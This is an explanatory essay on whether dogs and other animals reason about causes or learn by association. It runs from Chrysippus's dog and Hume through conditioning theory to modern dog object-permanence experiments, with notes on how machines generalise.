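# Do dogs and other animals reason about causes, and what does the answer say about how machines generalise?

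## Association, causal models, object permanence and generalisation

Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mental abilities across species, disagree about whether animals reason about causes. Dogs, rats, apes and crows often act sensibly when an object goes out of sight or when familiar circumstances change. Some researchers think the animals represent hidden objects and know, in some form, what causes what. Others think learned association, the gradual linking of events that tend to occur together, is enough to explain the behaviour. Philosophers discussed a version of the question in antiquity. In the last decade it has also entered debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers take animals as evidence that machines cannot learn to generalise from data alone, and others disagree.

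A dog watches a ball roll behind a sofa and runs round to the far end to meet it. The associative explanation needs two learned links. Balls that vanished at one end of a piece of furniture have often appeared at the other, so seeing a ball vanish now makes the dog expect it to reappear there. Running to the far end has also often ended with a ball in the dog's mouth, so the dog does it again. Neither link requires the dog to represent the ball as existing while it is out of sight. On the model-based explanation, the dog expects the ball at the far end because it represents the ball as still existing behind the sofa and still moving at roughly the same speed.

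Lõoke, Kanizsar and colleagues (2022), in *Dogs' ability to follow temporarily invisible moving objects*, point out that the eyes of monkeys and humans keep moving along an object's path for a short time after the object disappears. If dogs' eyes do the same, a dog that seems to track a hidden object may simply be following its own gaze.

All of these explanations predict the same run, so the run doesn't favour any of them. Their predictions differ when something changes. Suppose the dog has seen someone push a heavy box into the space behind the sofa. A dog with only the two links should run to the far end as usual, while a dog that represents the ball and knows that boxes stop balls should not. A defender of association can still reply that the dog has seen boxes stop balls before. The same reply works for almost any household scene, which is one reason experimenters build unusual apparatus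 and stage events that an animal cannot have encountered.

### The basic terms

An **association** is a learned link between events that tend to occur together, and it carries no information about which causes which. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of salt and pepper. Thinking of one brings the other to mind directly, without a rule or inference. Each pairing strengthens the link, and *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this to walkers wearing a footpath deeper. A link can be stronger in one direction, since people who always hear "salt and pepper" pass more easily from salt to pepper than back. But the order of events does not establish cause, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

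A **causal model** is a representation of what causes what, which can be used to predict the result of an action, even one that nobody has tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter together produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, a cook who has never seen this done can still work out that the meat will cook and that the gas knob will stay where it was.

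A causal model can be very sparse. In *Rational Rats*, Blaisdell and Waldmann argue that an animal may distinguish causes from effects without knowing anything about the physics that connects them. They add that behaviour which fits a causal model does not show that the animal carries out the model's calculations, consciously or otherwise. They want to know whether the animal learns more than which events occur together.

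**Object permanence** means representing an object as still existing, at some place, while one cannot perceive it. A person relies on it when they return to a drawer for keys they put there an hour earlier. Psychologists test it with hiding games. In a visible displacement, the animal sees the object go into its hiding place. In an invisible displacement, it sees only a container that carries the object there, such as a cup that passes behind a screen and comes back empty. Some hiding games also require inference by exclusion, which means concluding that the reward is in one place because it is not in the others. Object permanence does not amount to a causal model, since a dog might keep track of a hidden ball without knowing what set it rolling.

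In a **violation-of-expectation test**, researchers show a possible event and an impossible one, and treat longer looking or wider pupils as a sign of surprise. With machines, the sign is a larger prediction error. Most people would stare at a ball that rolled off a table and hung in the air, an example that *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (Liu, Lydic and colleagues, 2024) takes from work with infants. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* (Völter, Tomašić and colleagues, 2023) reports a test close to the sofa case, in which fourteen pet dogs watched an animated ball roll past a pole too narrow to hide it. When the ball vanished instead of coming out on the other side, the dogs looked longer at the pole and their pupils widened.

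Völter and Huber (2021), in *Dogs' looking times and pupil dilation response reveal expectations about contact causality*, accept that looking time and pupil size are indirect and unspecific signs, since many things can change them. Paulus (2022), writing about infants, goes much further and thinks psychologists should give up the method because it rests on too many questionable assumptions. Experimenters can meet part of the objection by matching the two events in colour, speed and position, as Völter and Huber did, but this still leaves open where the expectation came from. A dog that had merely learned to associate a ball going behind an object with a ball coming out would also be surprised when none came out.

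**Generalisation** means performing well on cases that differ from those one learned from. Someone who learned to drive in one car can usually drive a hired one. Generalising is harder when the circumstances themselves change, which machine learning researchers call distribution shift. On ice, for example, pressing the brake no longer stops the car as it usually does. Causal knowledge should help in such cases. *Understanding of and reasoning about object–object relationships in long-tailed macaques?* opens with the example of a stormy day on which wind bends the trees. Someone who knows that the wind moves the trees can infer what the wind will do on a beach with no trees, while someone who has only linked bending trees with wind has no basis for that inference.

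### Seeing versus doing

A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing its needle down with a finger is not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a storm given an observed low reading as P(storm | low reading), and the probability of a storm when somebody has forced the reading low as P(storm | do(low reading)). The difference between seeing and doing is the difference between these two probabilities, and it can be large, as a small example shows.

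A light causes both a tone and food. On any occasion the light comes on with probability 0.1. The tone sounds with probability 0.9 if the light is on and 0.1 if it is off. Food arrives with probability 0.9 if the light is on and 0.05 if it is off. The tone and the food do not affect each other, so any connection between them comes through the light. Over 10,000 occasions the average counts are these:

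| | Occasions | Tone sounds | Food comes | Both tone and food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| Light off | 9,000 | 900 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 855 |

Food comes on 1,350 of the 10,000 occasions, a probability of 0.135. The tone sounds on 1,800 occasions, and food comes on 855 of them, so P(food | tone) = 0.475. Hearing the tone raises the probability of food because it is evidence that the light is on. Half of all tones sound while the light is on, so hearing one raises the probability of the light from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of food is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

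If the listener can sound the tone by pressing a button, and presses it regardless of the light, the tone is no longer evidence that the light is on. The light is still on with probability 0.1, so P(food | do(tone)) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. In a diagram with arrows from the light to the tone and from the light to the food, pressing the button removes only the arrow to the tone. Pearl calls this step "graph surgery". It is legitimate only if the press alone determines whether the tone sounds, is independent of everything else that brings food, and does not bring food except through the tone. A listener who pressed only when the light was on would learn nothing about the tone's own effect.

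A learner that stores only the link between tone and food has one number, 0.475, for both situations, so it will expect food about three and a half times too often after pressing the button. This is a failure of the hard form of generalisation, because the button has changed the circumstances under which the link arose. The learner could form a second link, between its own presses and food, but only by pressing many times and seeing what followed. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, find this weakness in theories that assign prediction to one kind of conditioning and action to another. On those theories, a learner who has only watched cannot predict what an action will do.

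People can predict the effects of an action after only observing events. Waldmann and Hagmayer ran four experiments in which participants first only observed and then made predictions. Their predictions depended on whether an event had merely happened or someone had caused it. In one scenario, a substance in animals' blood raises the levels of two others, H and X, and X in turn raises S. Seeing a high level of H implies a high level of S, but injecting H leaves the chance of a high S at its base rate of one half. In a second scenario, H leads to S through a chain of causes, so seeing a high level of H and injecting H lead to the same prediction about S. A learner therefore cannot simply assume that its own actions predict nothing. Blaisdell and Waldmann tested rats on the light, tone and food arrangement, with a lever in place of the button.

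The counts in the table fit more than one causal model. Suppose the tone caused the light and the light caused the food. The tone sounds on 1,800 of 10,000 occasions, and the light comes on in half of those and in 100 of the remaining 8,200. Every count in the table stays the same, but pressing the button now brings food with probability 0.475. More observations of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. Noticing that the light comes on before the tone would rule out the second model, and so would pressing the button.

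### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions about causes into three levels. **Association** questions, written P(y | x), concern how likely y is given that one has observed x. His example is how much more likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. **Intervention** questions, written P(y | do(x), z), concern how likely y is if somebody sets x and then observes z, such as what will happen to sales if a shop doubles its price. **Counterfactual** questions, written P(yₓ | x′, y′), concern how likely y would have been had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. For example, a person whose headache went away after an aspirin may wonder whether it would have gone anyway. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two levels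 by time, since interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual ones about the past. In the example of the light, a counterfactual question is whether the food that followed a tone would have come without the tone. It would have, because the food depended on the light.

Someone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. The two models that fit the same table are a simple example.

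The theorem applies to data without causal assumptions, and adding a few assumptions can make a big difference. If the learner already knows that the light causes both tone and food, and that nothing else connects them, the table is enough to calculate the chance of food when the tone is made to sound. The learner takes the chance of food given the tone, separately for light on and light off, and weights each by how often that state of the light occurs: P(food | do(tone)) = Σ P(food | tone, light) P(light), summed over the two states of the light. This gives 0.135 again, without anyone pressing the button. Much of the argument over machines is about where such assumptions could come from, and Pearl placed most of the learning machines of 2019 at the level of association.

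### Three questions that the dispute tends to merge

Whether animals have causal models is a question about what an adult animal can do. The evidence is how animals behave when a causal model and a stored association predict different things. The answer may differ between species and tasks. For example, a rat might distinguish between events it observes and events it causes, yet fail every test with a hidden object.

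Another question is whether animals learn those models. Blaisdell and Waldmann mention two proposals about humans: that infants are born with a tendency to interpret events as the work of hidden forces, and that they come to interpret events causally by changing things through their own actions. They think both probably play a part but admit that little is known about how much each contributes. Experience clearly matters in some cases. Lõoke and colleagues found that dogs showed no surprise when a ball took too long to come out from behind a panel, unless they had first watched it pass at its normal speed. This result concerns timing, and doesn't show whether the dogs needed any experience to expect the ball to come out at all.

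Neither answer about animals settles whether machines trained on data lack causal models. If a newly hatched chick turned out to have inborn knowledge of objects, that would show that such knowledge can exist before individual learning, but not that a learner could never acquire it. If dogs turned out to rely on association alone, machines might still do better.

The phrase "learning from data alone", meaning learning without built-in knowledge of objects or causes, also covers different kinds of data. Video records events that the learner only watches. Text is also a record, but it includes many reports of what happened when people did something. A program that acts and records the results collects data from its own interventions, as a child does in play. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) says that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by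 trial and reward, can answer questions at Pearl's second level. Many current systems learn from more than one of these sources. Some build a **world model**, a learned internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, including after an action. Whether a world model counts as a causal model depends on whether its predictions stay right for actions that were absent from its training, which is the same test the listener faces with the button.

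## From Chrysippus's dog to the laws of conditioning: antiquity to 1972

### A dog at a crossroads

A hunting dog that has lost sight of its prey comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek Sceptic of about the second century AD, credits the example to Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC. In the translation in Project Gutenberg's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, the dog "potentially" reasons that its prey took one of the three roads, that it did not take either of the two without scent, and that it therefore took the third.

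Stoic logicians accepted five forms of argument without proof. The fifth is "A or B; not A; therefore B", and a dog facing three roads would have to use it twice. Some hiding games require the same inference by exclusion.

Sextus told the story to embarrass the Stoics, who held that animals lack reason. He wanted to show that human impressions are no more trustworthy than those of other animals, and he picked the dog because people thought it the most contemptible animal. Floridi argues in *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog* that Chrysippus probably invented the dog to teach a point of logic, since elsewhere he called animals mindless.

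Other ancient writers argued over what the dog was doing. A speaker in Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium* (translated 1957) objects that the dog does not need the syllogism, because the track and the scent show it where the prey went. As Floridi explains the objection, the dog has followed a trail as far as the crossroads and can go on following it. A character in a dialogue by Philo of Alexandria tells a version that is harder to explain by scent. The dog reaches a deep shaft with a trail on either side, tests both trails, and jumps into the shaft without sniffing. But Philo attributed this to a natural capacity. He argued that if the dog was using a syllogism, then so was everyone who ever looked for anything, which he thought absurd. Porphyry, in the third century, held that animals differ from humans only in degree.

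None of these writers reports a test on a real dog, and the story fits more explanations than they considered. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009), argues that the dog could be weighing probabilities over a mental map. Suppose the three roads start out equally likely, and the dog smells a trail nine times in ten when there is one. After two roads without scent, the third has a probability of 1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 1), or about 0.83. That is high enough to justify running, though a dog that reasoned this way should be readier to turn back than one that had deduced the answer. A dog could also have learned from earlier hunts that prey tends to turn up on the path it has not yet sniffed. Modern experimenters test whether dogs reason by exclusion by hiding food in cups, which lets them control what the dog knows.

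In the seventeenth century René Descartes denied that animals reason and regarded them as well-made machines. He argued, in a passage Floridi quotes, that a machine might match or outdo people at some things but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it acted only from the arrangement of its parts. Floridi remarks that this argument about generalisation can still be used against computers.

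### Hume on custom

The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed with the Stoics' critics that animals and people are alike, but he reached this view by lowering his estimate of human reason. In *Of the Reason of Animals*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, he describes an old greyhound that leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and places itself where the hare will double back. The greyhound infers something it can't yet see, and Hume thinks it does so purely from experience of earlier hunts.

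He then asks whether the greyhound could have reached its conclusion by argument. The argument would need the premise that similar causes will go on having similar effects. Hume says that if there is a good argument for that premise, even philosophers struggle to find it, so a dog can't be relying on it. Children, most adults and philosophers in daily life can't be relying on it either. They all expect the usual result because they have met it often before, and Hume calls this **custom**. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had used the same point as a test for theories of mind. If people and animals do the same thing, one explanation must cover both, and a theory too refined to fit a dog or a child is probably false of adults too.

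Showing that a dog relies on association would therefore not show that it lacks something people normally use. Hume did allow that people reason better than animals, and he gave his reasons in a note. People can follow longer chains of consequences, they learn from books and conversation, and with care they can separate the circumstance on which an effect depends from others that happen to accompany it. That last skill is very close to telling a cause from a mere sign, as with the barometer and the storm. Hume treats it as a difference in skill between minds that all rely on custom. The experiments by Waldmann and Hagmayer count against him here, because their participants had only watched events and still predicted different results for seeing and doing, and a habit of expecting one event after another would not by itself produce that difference.

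### Morgan's Canon and Thorndike's boxes

In the late nineteenth century, researchers began to watch how animals learned their tricks. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, that could open a garden gate by putting its head under the latch and lifting. Morgan had watched the habit form, and he described it in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. At first Tony ran along the wall beside the gate and looked out between the bars in different places, until it happened to put its head under the latch. It needed nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before it went straight to the right place. A passer-by who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that Tony understood latches.

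Morgan also threw a rubber ball into a corner where two walls met, so that it bounced off to the left. By the fourth day Tony was taking a short cut to meet it. On the fifth day Morgan threw the ball at the other wall, so that it bounced to the right. Tony ran left and searched for eleven minutes. After some days of balls to the right Tony learned that short cut, but then a ball to the left baffled it again. It never learned to use the direction of the throw to predict the bounce. This is a small case in which a learned link failed when circumstances changed. It is better evidence than the gate, because Morgan changed something and saw the dog go wrong.

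**Morgan's Canon**, best known in its 1894 form, is the rule that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan thought that people inevitably interpret other minds by their own, and he compared the psychologist to a chronometer that cannot open other clocks and so assumes that they all have a mainspring, when some run on weights. He warned that an explanation's simplicity "is no necessary criterion of its truth" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), but many later writers took the canon to mean that the simplest explanation is best. Simplicity is also hard to measure. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) apply the canon to rats and favour associative explanations, but they concede that it's unclear whether a few higher processes are more complex than many lower ones.

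Even in Morgan's time the two sorts of explanation were hard to tell apart. He discussed a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery to a drain nearly every morning, and one day ran straight to the drain and caught it there. Morgan said the sight of the rabbit had suggested the drain to the dog. The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse replied that the dog wanted a rabbit, not a drain, so it must have judged that the rabbit would run there. Morgan answered that an expectation of "rabbit at the drain" was what he had meant by association. Voudouris (2025) argues in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology* that the whole distinction is a by-product of how psychologists come up with hypotheses.

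The American psychologist Edward Thorndike replaced anecdotes with repeated measurements. For his 1898 monograph *Animal Intelligence*, he shut hungry cats, and a few dogs, in small slatted boxes with food in view outside. Pulling a loop, pressing a lever or stepping on a platform opened the door. He put each animal back repeatedly and plotted how long it took to escape. The times fell from minutes to seconds, but gradually and unevenly. Thorndike argued that if a cat had worked out the mechanism, its times would have dropped suddenly and stayed low. He concluded that success had slowly strengthened the movement that opened the door, while the useless movements had died away. Cats that had watched another cat escape did no better when their own turn came.

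In some boxes Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. The cats learned this too, and over time the lick shrank to a slight movement. A cat had no way to work out why licking should open a door, so these results show that cats can learn to get out without understanding how. They don't show that cats would fail to understand a mechanism they could see. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler raised this objection to the boxes, since many of their workings were hidden from the animal.

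**Clever Hans** was a horse in Berlin that tapped out answers to sums with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904, and his owner seems to have believed in him sincerely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was nearly always right when both were true and mostly wrong otherwise. He was watching for a tiny head movement that people made without noticing when he reached the right number. According to *If We Could Talk to the Animals*, he needed no mathematics, because body language determined when he stopped tapping. Pfungst's method became a standard control, and an experimenter who knows where the food is can still spoil a test of a dog by unknowingly giving it cues.

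### Köhler's apes and Tolman's rats

Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 and described them in *The Mentality of Apes* (1917). He put fruit out of reach and left everything needed to get it in plain view. One ape, Sultan, had two bamboo sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars. Sultan failed for more than an hour. Later, while playing with the sticks, the ape happened to hold them in line and pushed the thin one into the hollow end of the thick one. Sultan at once ran to the bars and pulled in the banana. Other apes moved boxes under hanging fruit and climbed on them. The apes found such solutions suddenly and then repeated them readily, which Köhler took as a sign of insight into the situation.

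Thorndike had looked for this sudden drop in his curves, but earlier experience can also produce a sudden solution. Most of Köhler's apes had lived in the wild, and nobody knew what they had done with sticks there. In 1945 Herbert Birch gave young captive chimpanzees a food-raking problem, and most failed. After three days of free play with sticks, all of them solved it quickly. Play could have taught them a general fact about sticks or just a set of useful movements. Köhler noticed that his apes had little grasp of balance and would stack boxes in ways that could not stand, so an ape might know that a box brings it nearer to the fruit without knowing what holds the box up.

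The American psychologist Edward Tolman disputed a different part of Thorndike's account, the idea that reward forms a link. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer errors. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth made about as few errors as the rats fed there from the start. They had learned the maze without food, and used that knowledge once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this **latent learning**, and Tolman later described such rats as having a "cognitive map".

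The result rules out the view that animals learn only what reward stamps in. It doesn't rule out association, because a rat could link each place with the next as it passes through. Rats that have learned to find a hidden platform in a pool from one starting point provide better evidence for a map, because they swim directly to it from new ones. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region, do not. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, accepts these findings but argues that a map can be just stored spatial information, which fixed routines use without any reasoning. A map of places also isn't a causal model, because it gives the rat a route but no information about what would happen if somebody moved a wall.

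### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Leon Kamin's experiments in the late 1960s showed associationists that learning depends on more than how often two events occur together. He taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then presented the noise together with a light, again followed by the shock. These rats showed little fear of the light alone. Rats trained only with the noise and light together did fear it, although the light had been paired with the shock just as often for both groups. The earlier training had "blocked" learning about the light.

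In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains this. Each cue has a strength V, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome from it. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β on the outcome, and together they set the speed of learning. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome does not come. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The bracket is therefore the difference between what happened and what the animal expected, and the animal learns nothing when that difference is zero.

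Take a tone followed by food, with αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1. The tone starts at zero.

- Trial 1: 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3, so V = 0.3.
- Trial 2: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21, so V = 0.51.
- Trial 3: 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.147, so V = 0.657.

The steps shrink as the food becomes less surprising. The experimenter then adds a light and keeps giving food, with the same αβ for both cues. The first column of strengths below starts with the tone at 0.657, and the second starts with both cues at zero.

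| Trial with tone and light | Light's strength, tone already trained | Light's strength, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.161 | 0.468 |

After three such trials the light has about a third of the strength it would otherwise have had. If the tone's strength had reached 1 before the light appeared, the light would have gained nothing. A person might justify the same behaviour by saying that the tone already accounts for the food. The rule produces it by subtraction, so blocking alone is poor evidence that an animal reasons about causes.

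Engineers already had the same equation. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a method for training an artificial neuron, a device that multiplies each input x by an adjustable weight w and adds up the results. After each example, every weight changes by

Δw = η(d − Σwx)x

where d is the correct output and η sets the speed of learning. If x is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with w for V, d for λ and η for αβ. Widrow and Hoff derived it by asking which small change in the weights most quickly reduces the squared error (d − Σwx)². Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with many layers, extends the same idea, so modern machine learning and the theory of conditioning share a learning rule.

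However, the networks don't share every limit of the 1972 rule. Dwyer and Burgess describe rats that were rewarded for pressing a lever when either of two lights was on, but not when both were. The rats learned to press more for a single light than for both. The rule can't produce this if each light has only its own strength, because each strength would have to be 1 and their sum 0. Associationists can add an extra cue for the combination, and a network with a layer between input and output can learn one.

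Neither equation represents the direction of causation or who produced an event. In both, a falling barometer gains strength as a predictor of storms just as a real cause would, and it keeps that strength when somebody pushes the needle down.

Suppose a learner applies the rule, with a small, constant learning rate, to the earlier example of the light, the tone and the food. If it cannot see the light, the background settles at a strength of about 0.06 and the tone at about 0.415. Their sum, 0.475, is the right prediction when the learner hears the tone, but not when it sounds the tone itself by pressing the button. If the learner can see the light, competition between the cues reduces the tone's strength to zero, which is correct for pressing the button. But the learner then expects almost no food when it hears the tone with the light out of view.

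An associationist can treat the press as one more cue. For the learner that cannot see the light, the strength of the press starts at zero and has to fall to −0.34 to bring the total down to 0.135. This takes many presses, most of them without food.

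## Do dogs know where a hidden object is? Tests from 1981 to 2023

The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no term for the location of an object that an animal cannot see. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied infants' understanding of hidden objects by hiding toys and watching where the infants searched, and published his account in 1937. Comparative psychologists later adapted his tests for other species. *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018), a review of dog cognition, describes how strongly his ideas have influenced research on the way animals deal with objects.

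### Six stages and two kinds of test

Piaget thought that infants acquire object permanence in six stages over their first two years, by interacting with the things around them. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* (2025) outlines the stages. In the first two, infants do not search for an object that is completely out of sight, and in the third they can retrieve one that is only partly covered. At Stage 4, which *Where's the cookie?* places between 8 and 12 months, they find a toy hidden in one place. But if they then see it moved to a second place, they still search the first, which psychologists call the A-not-B error. At Stage 5, from about 12 to 18 months, they follow a toy through several hiding places as long as they see each move. At Stage 6, between 18 and 24 months, they can also find a toy that was moved while they could not see it.

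Researchers use visible displacement to test for Stage 5 and invisible displacement to test for Stage 6. Gagnon and Doré (1993), in *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems*, gave dogs both tests with the same equipment. Four identical white boxes, open at the back, stood in a semicircle on the floor. One experimenter held the dog a metre and a half away. In a visible trial, a second experimenter stood behind the boxes, jiggled a rubber toy on a thread to catch the dog's attention, moved it in full view to one of the boxes and left it behind that box. The first experimenter then let the dog go. During these trials, a small container stood at one end of the semicircle and did not move.

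The invisible trial had five steps:

1. The experimenter moved the toy into the container while the container's open side faced the dog.
2. She turned the container round, so that the dog could no longer see the toy, and moved it behind one of the boxes.
3. Behind the box, she took the toy out and left it there.
4. She brought the container out and turned it again to show the dog that it was empty.
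5. She returned the container to one end of the semicircle.

The dog sees everything except the third step. To work out where the toy is, it has to remember that the toy was in the container, notice that the container is now empty, and infer that the toy stayed behind the box. But a dog could also find the toy by going to the last box the container touched. Psychologists call this a local rule, and most of the debate about dogs is over whether such rules explain their successes. A dog choosing at random among four boxes would be right a quarter of the time.

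### The first results, 1981 to 1993

In 1981 Triana and Pasnak reported that dogs could solve invisible displacements. Most of the evidence came a decade later from Gagnon and Doré in Quebec. In *Search Behavior in Various Breeds of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris)* (1992), they found that terriers, sporting dogs and working dogs did equally well. The dogs solved invisible displacements, though less often than visible ones, and did better if they had taken the visible tests first. In a second experiment the researchers masked the smell of the toy and the boxes, and concluded that the dogs were relying on what they had seen.

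In their 1993 experiments, Gagnon and Doré tried to explain why dogs find the invisible test harder. They added two intermediate kinds of trial and gave eleven dogs 96 trials of each kind.

| What the dog saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Toy moves to the box in view; container stays still | 97.6% |
| Toy and container move to the box side by side; toy goes behind the box in view; container returns | 79.0% |
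| Toy and container move side by side; toy goes into the container just before the container goes behind the box; container returns empty | 64.2% |
| Toy travels inside the container all the way; container returns empty | 48.2% |

In both kinds of trial the dog sees the toy go behind the box, so the first drop, of nearly 19 points, comes from the container's movement. Gagnon and Doré thought that the container's return interfered with the dog's memory of the hiding place. The last drop, of 16 points, occurs when the toy is out of sight on the way to the box. The unseen transfer accounts for most of the 15 points in between. So about two thirds of the gap between the standard visible and invisible tests is unrelated to the inference that Piaget cared about.

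In a second experiment, ten dogs had to wait up to 20 seconds before searching. Their success on invisible trials stayed at about 40% whether they waited or not. Most of them looked away from the right box during the wait, so they weren't relying just on keeping their eyes on it. In earlier studies, cats had dropped to chance after 20 seconds even on visible trials.

Gagnon and Doré also looked for signs of a local rule. They argued that dogs learning such a rule should improve from session to session. On standard invisible trials, the dogs were better than chance in the first session and improved very little after that. This is good evidence against a rule learned during the experiment, but not against a habit the dogs already had. A pet dog has watched people put things in and take things out of containers for years, and might well arrive with a tendency to search near whatever a person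 has just handled.

### The container beside the box

In 2004 Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf repeated the test with three boxes and varied where the container came to rest. The dogs found the toy when the container ended up next to the right box and failed when it did not. The container's final position still mattered when the experimenters hid the upper body of the person moving the toy, or moved the container to a second box as well. It made no difference to children of 18 and 24 months who took the same test. The researchers concluded that dogs use an associative rule, to search the box beside the container, and do not reconstruct the toy's journey.

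Their boxes differed in number and layout from those of Gagnon and Doré. In *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Fiset and LeBlanc (2007) therefore went back to four boxes with the container at one end of the row. They tested eleven Labrador retrievers and left one out of the analysis because it often didn't watch. They sprayed rose water to cover smells and played white noise to cover sounds. In half the sessions, two large barriers completely hid the person moving the toy.

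On visible trials the dogs were almost always right. On invisible trials they beat chance only when the toy was behind the box nearest the container's resting place. When it was behind one of the other three, their mistakes were mostly searches at that nearest box. Seeing the experimenter helped a little, but only when the toy was behind one of the two central boxes, where she was standing. Fiset and LeBlanc suggest that the dogs used her as a landmark. When she was visible, the dogs looked up at her face in about a fifth of the invisible trials, and they failed 93% of those. So seeing her also distracted the dogs, although a Clever Hans effect might have been expected to help them.

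Fiset and LeBlanc suggest that the dogs prefer the hiding place closest to the container because they last saw the toy go into the container and can see at the end that it is empty. Very few dogs check the container itself.

The dogs cannot have relied only on choosing the box beside the container. Fiset and LeBlanc hid the toy equally often at each of the four positions, counted from the container's resting place, so a dog that always chose the adjacent box would be right on exactly a quarter of the trials. A dog that did this on some trials and guessed on the others would also average a quarter, because its choices would still be unrelated to where the toy was. But the dogs did better than a quarter overall, even when they could not see the experimenter. Gagnon and Doré's dogs, in a similar layout, were right nearly half the time. In both experiments, the dogs' choices must have depended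 to some extent on where the toy had gone.

Dogs could find the toy by remembering its journey or by going to the last box the container visited. Collier-Baker and colleagues found that dogs fell to chance when the container visited another box after leaving the toy, which fits the second explanation. This result isn't decisive, because even a dog that reasoned perfectly couldn't know which of the two boxes held the toy unless it saw the empty container between the visits.

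### What a failed search can mean

A dog might fail an invisible displacement because it cannot represent the toy's unseen move, because it represents the move but loses track of it, or because it remembers the move but goes to something more eye-catching. In 2014 Corsin Müller and colleagues tested this by using a carrying device in *visible* displacements, where the dogs had no unseen move to infer. The dogs searched less accurately with the device than without it. Only two of the 42 dogs that started the study passed the controls in which the experimenters pretended to hide something. Müller's team thought that the device might overshadow what the dogs had seen, as a strong cue can overshadow a weak one in conditioning. The 79% that Gagnon and Doré reported twenty years earlier is the same effect.

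Comparing an ordinary visible test with an invisible one therefore overestimates the dogs' difficulty with unseen moves. The two middle rows of the table give a fairer comparison, because the container travels to the box and back in both. Even there, the dogs scored about 15 points lower when the transfer was unseen. Great apes do much better. In a study by Mathieu and colleagues that Gagnon and Doré cite, one chimpanzee made a single error in 60 invisible trials.

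Researchers can also avoid the device by moving the hiding place itself. In 1996 Doré and colleagues showed dogs an object going behind a screen, then moved the screen with the object still behind it. The dogs searched well if the screen's old position stayed empty, but badly if another screen with nothing behind it took that position.

In 2009, Holly Miller and colleagues at the University of Kentucky tested dogs with a wooden beam that turned on a central pivot and had an identical container at each end. The dog watched an experimenter put a bowl with a treat into one container. When the beam then turned 180 degrees, swapping the containers, the dogs chose correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and mostly went to where the treat had been. When the beam turned only 90 degrees, neither container ended up where the other had started, and the dogs were right 82% of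 the time. Dogs that stayed still while a barrier blocked their view of the turn were right 53% of the time, which suggests they were not finding the treat by smell.

The researchers also kept the beam still and led the dog around it. Dogs that walked 180 degrees around the beam chose correctly 81% of the time, although the treat was now on the opposite side of their bodies. They had evidently not just remembered whether the treat was on their left or right.

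The 180-degree failure seems weaker evidence that dogs lack object permanence given that young children, who are thought to have it, also struggle with such rotations. In experiments by Barth and Call, children of two and a half were generally below chance on a similar rotation once the researchers excluded the central container, which stays where it is. Several species of great ape had the same trouble.

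Miller and colleagues recognised that their dogs could have found the treat without representing anything unseen. The dogs had learned to link the bowl with food, and may have transferred some of that link to the container when they saw the bowl go into it. They could then have found the treat by watching that container as it moved. The researchers tested this in *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* (2009) by making the dogs wait, either behind a barrier or with the lights off. The wait made some dogs much less accurate but did not affect the accuracy of others. At least those unaffected dogs must have remembered where the container was, rather than relying on following it by eye.

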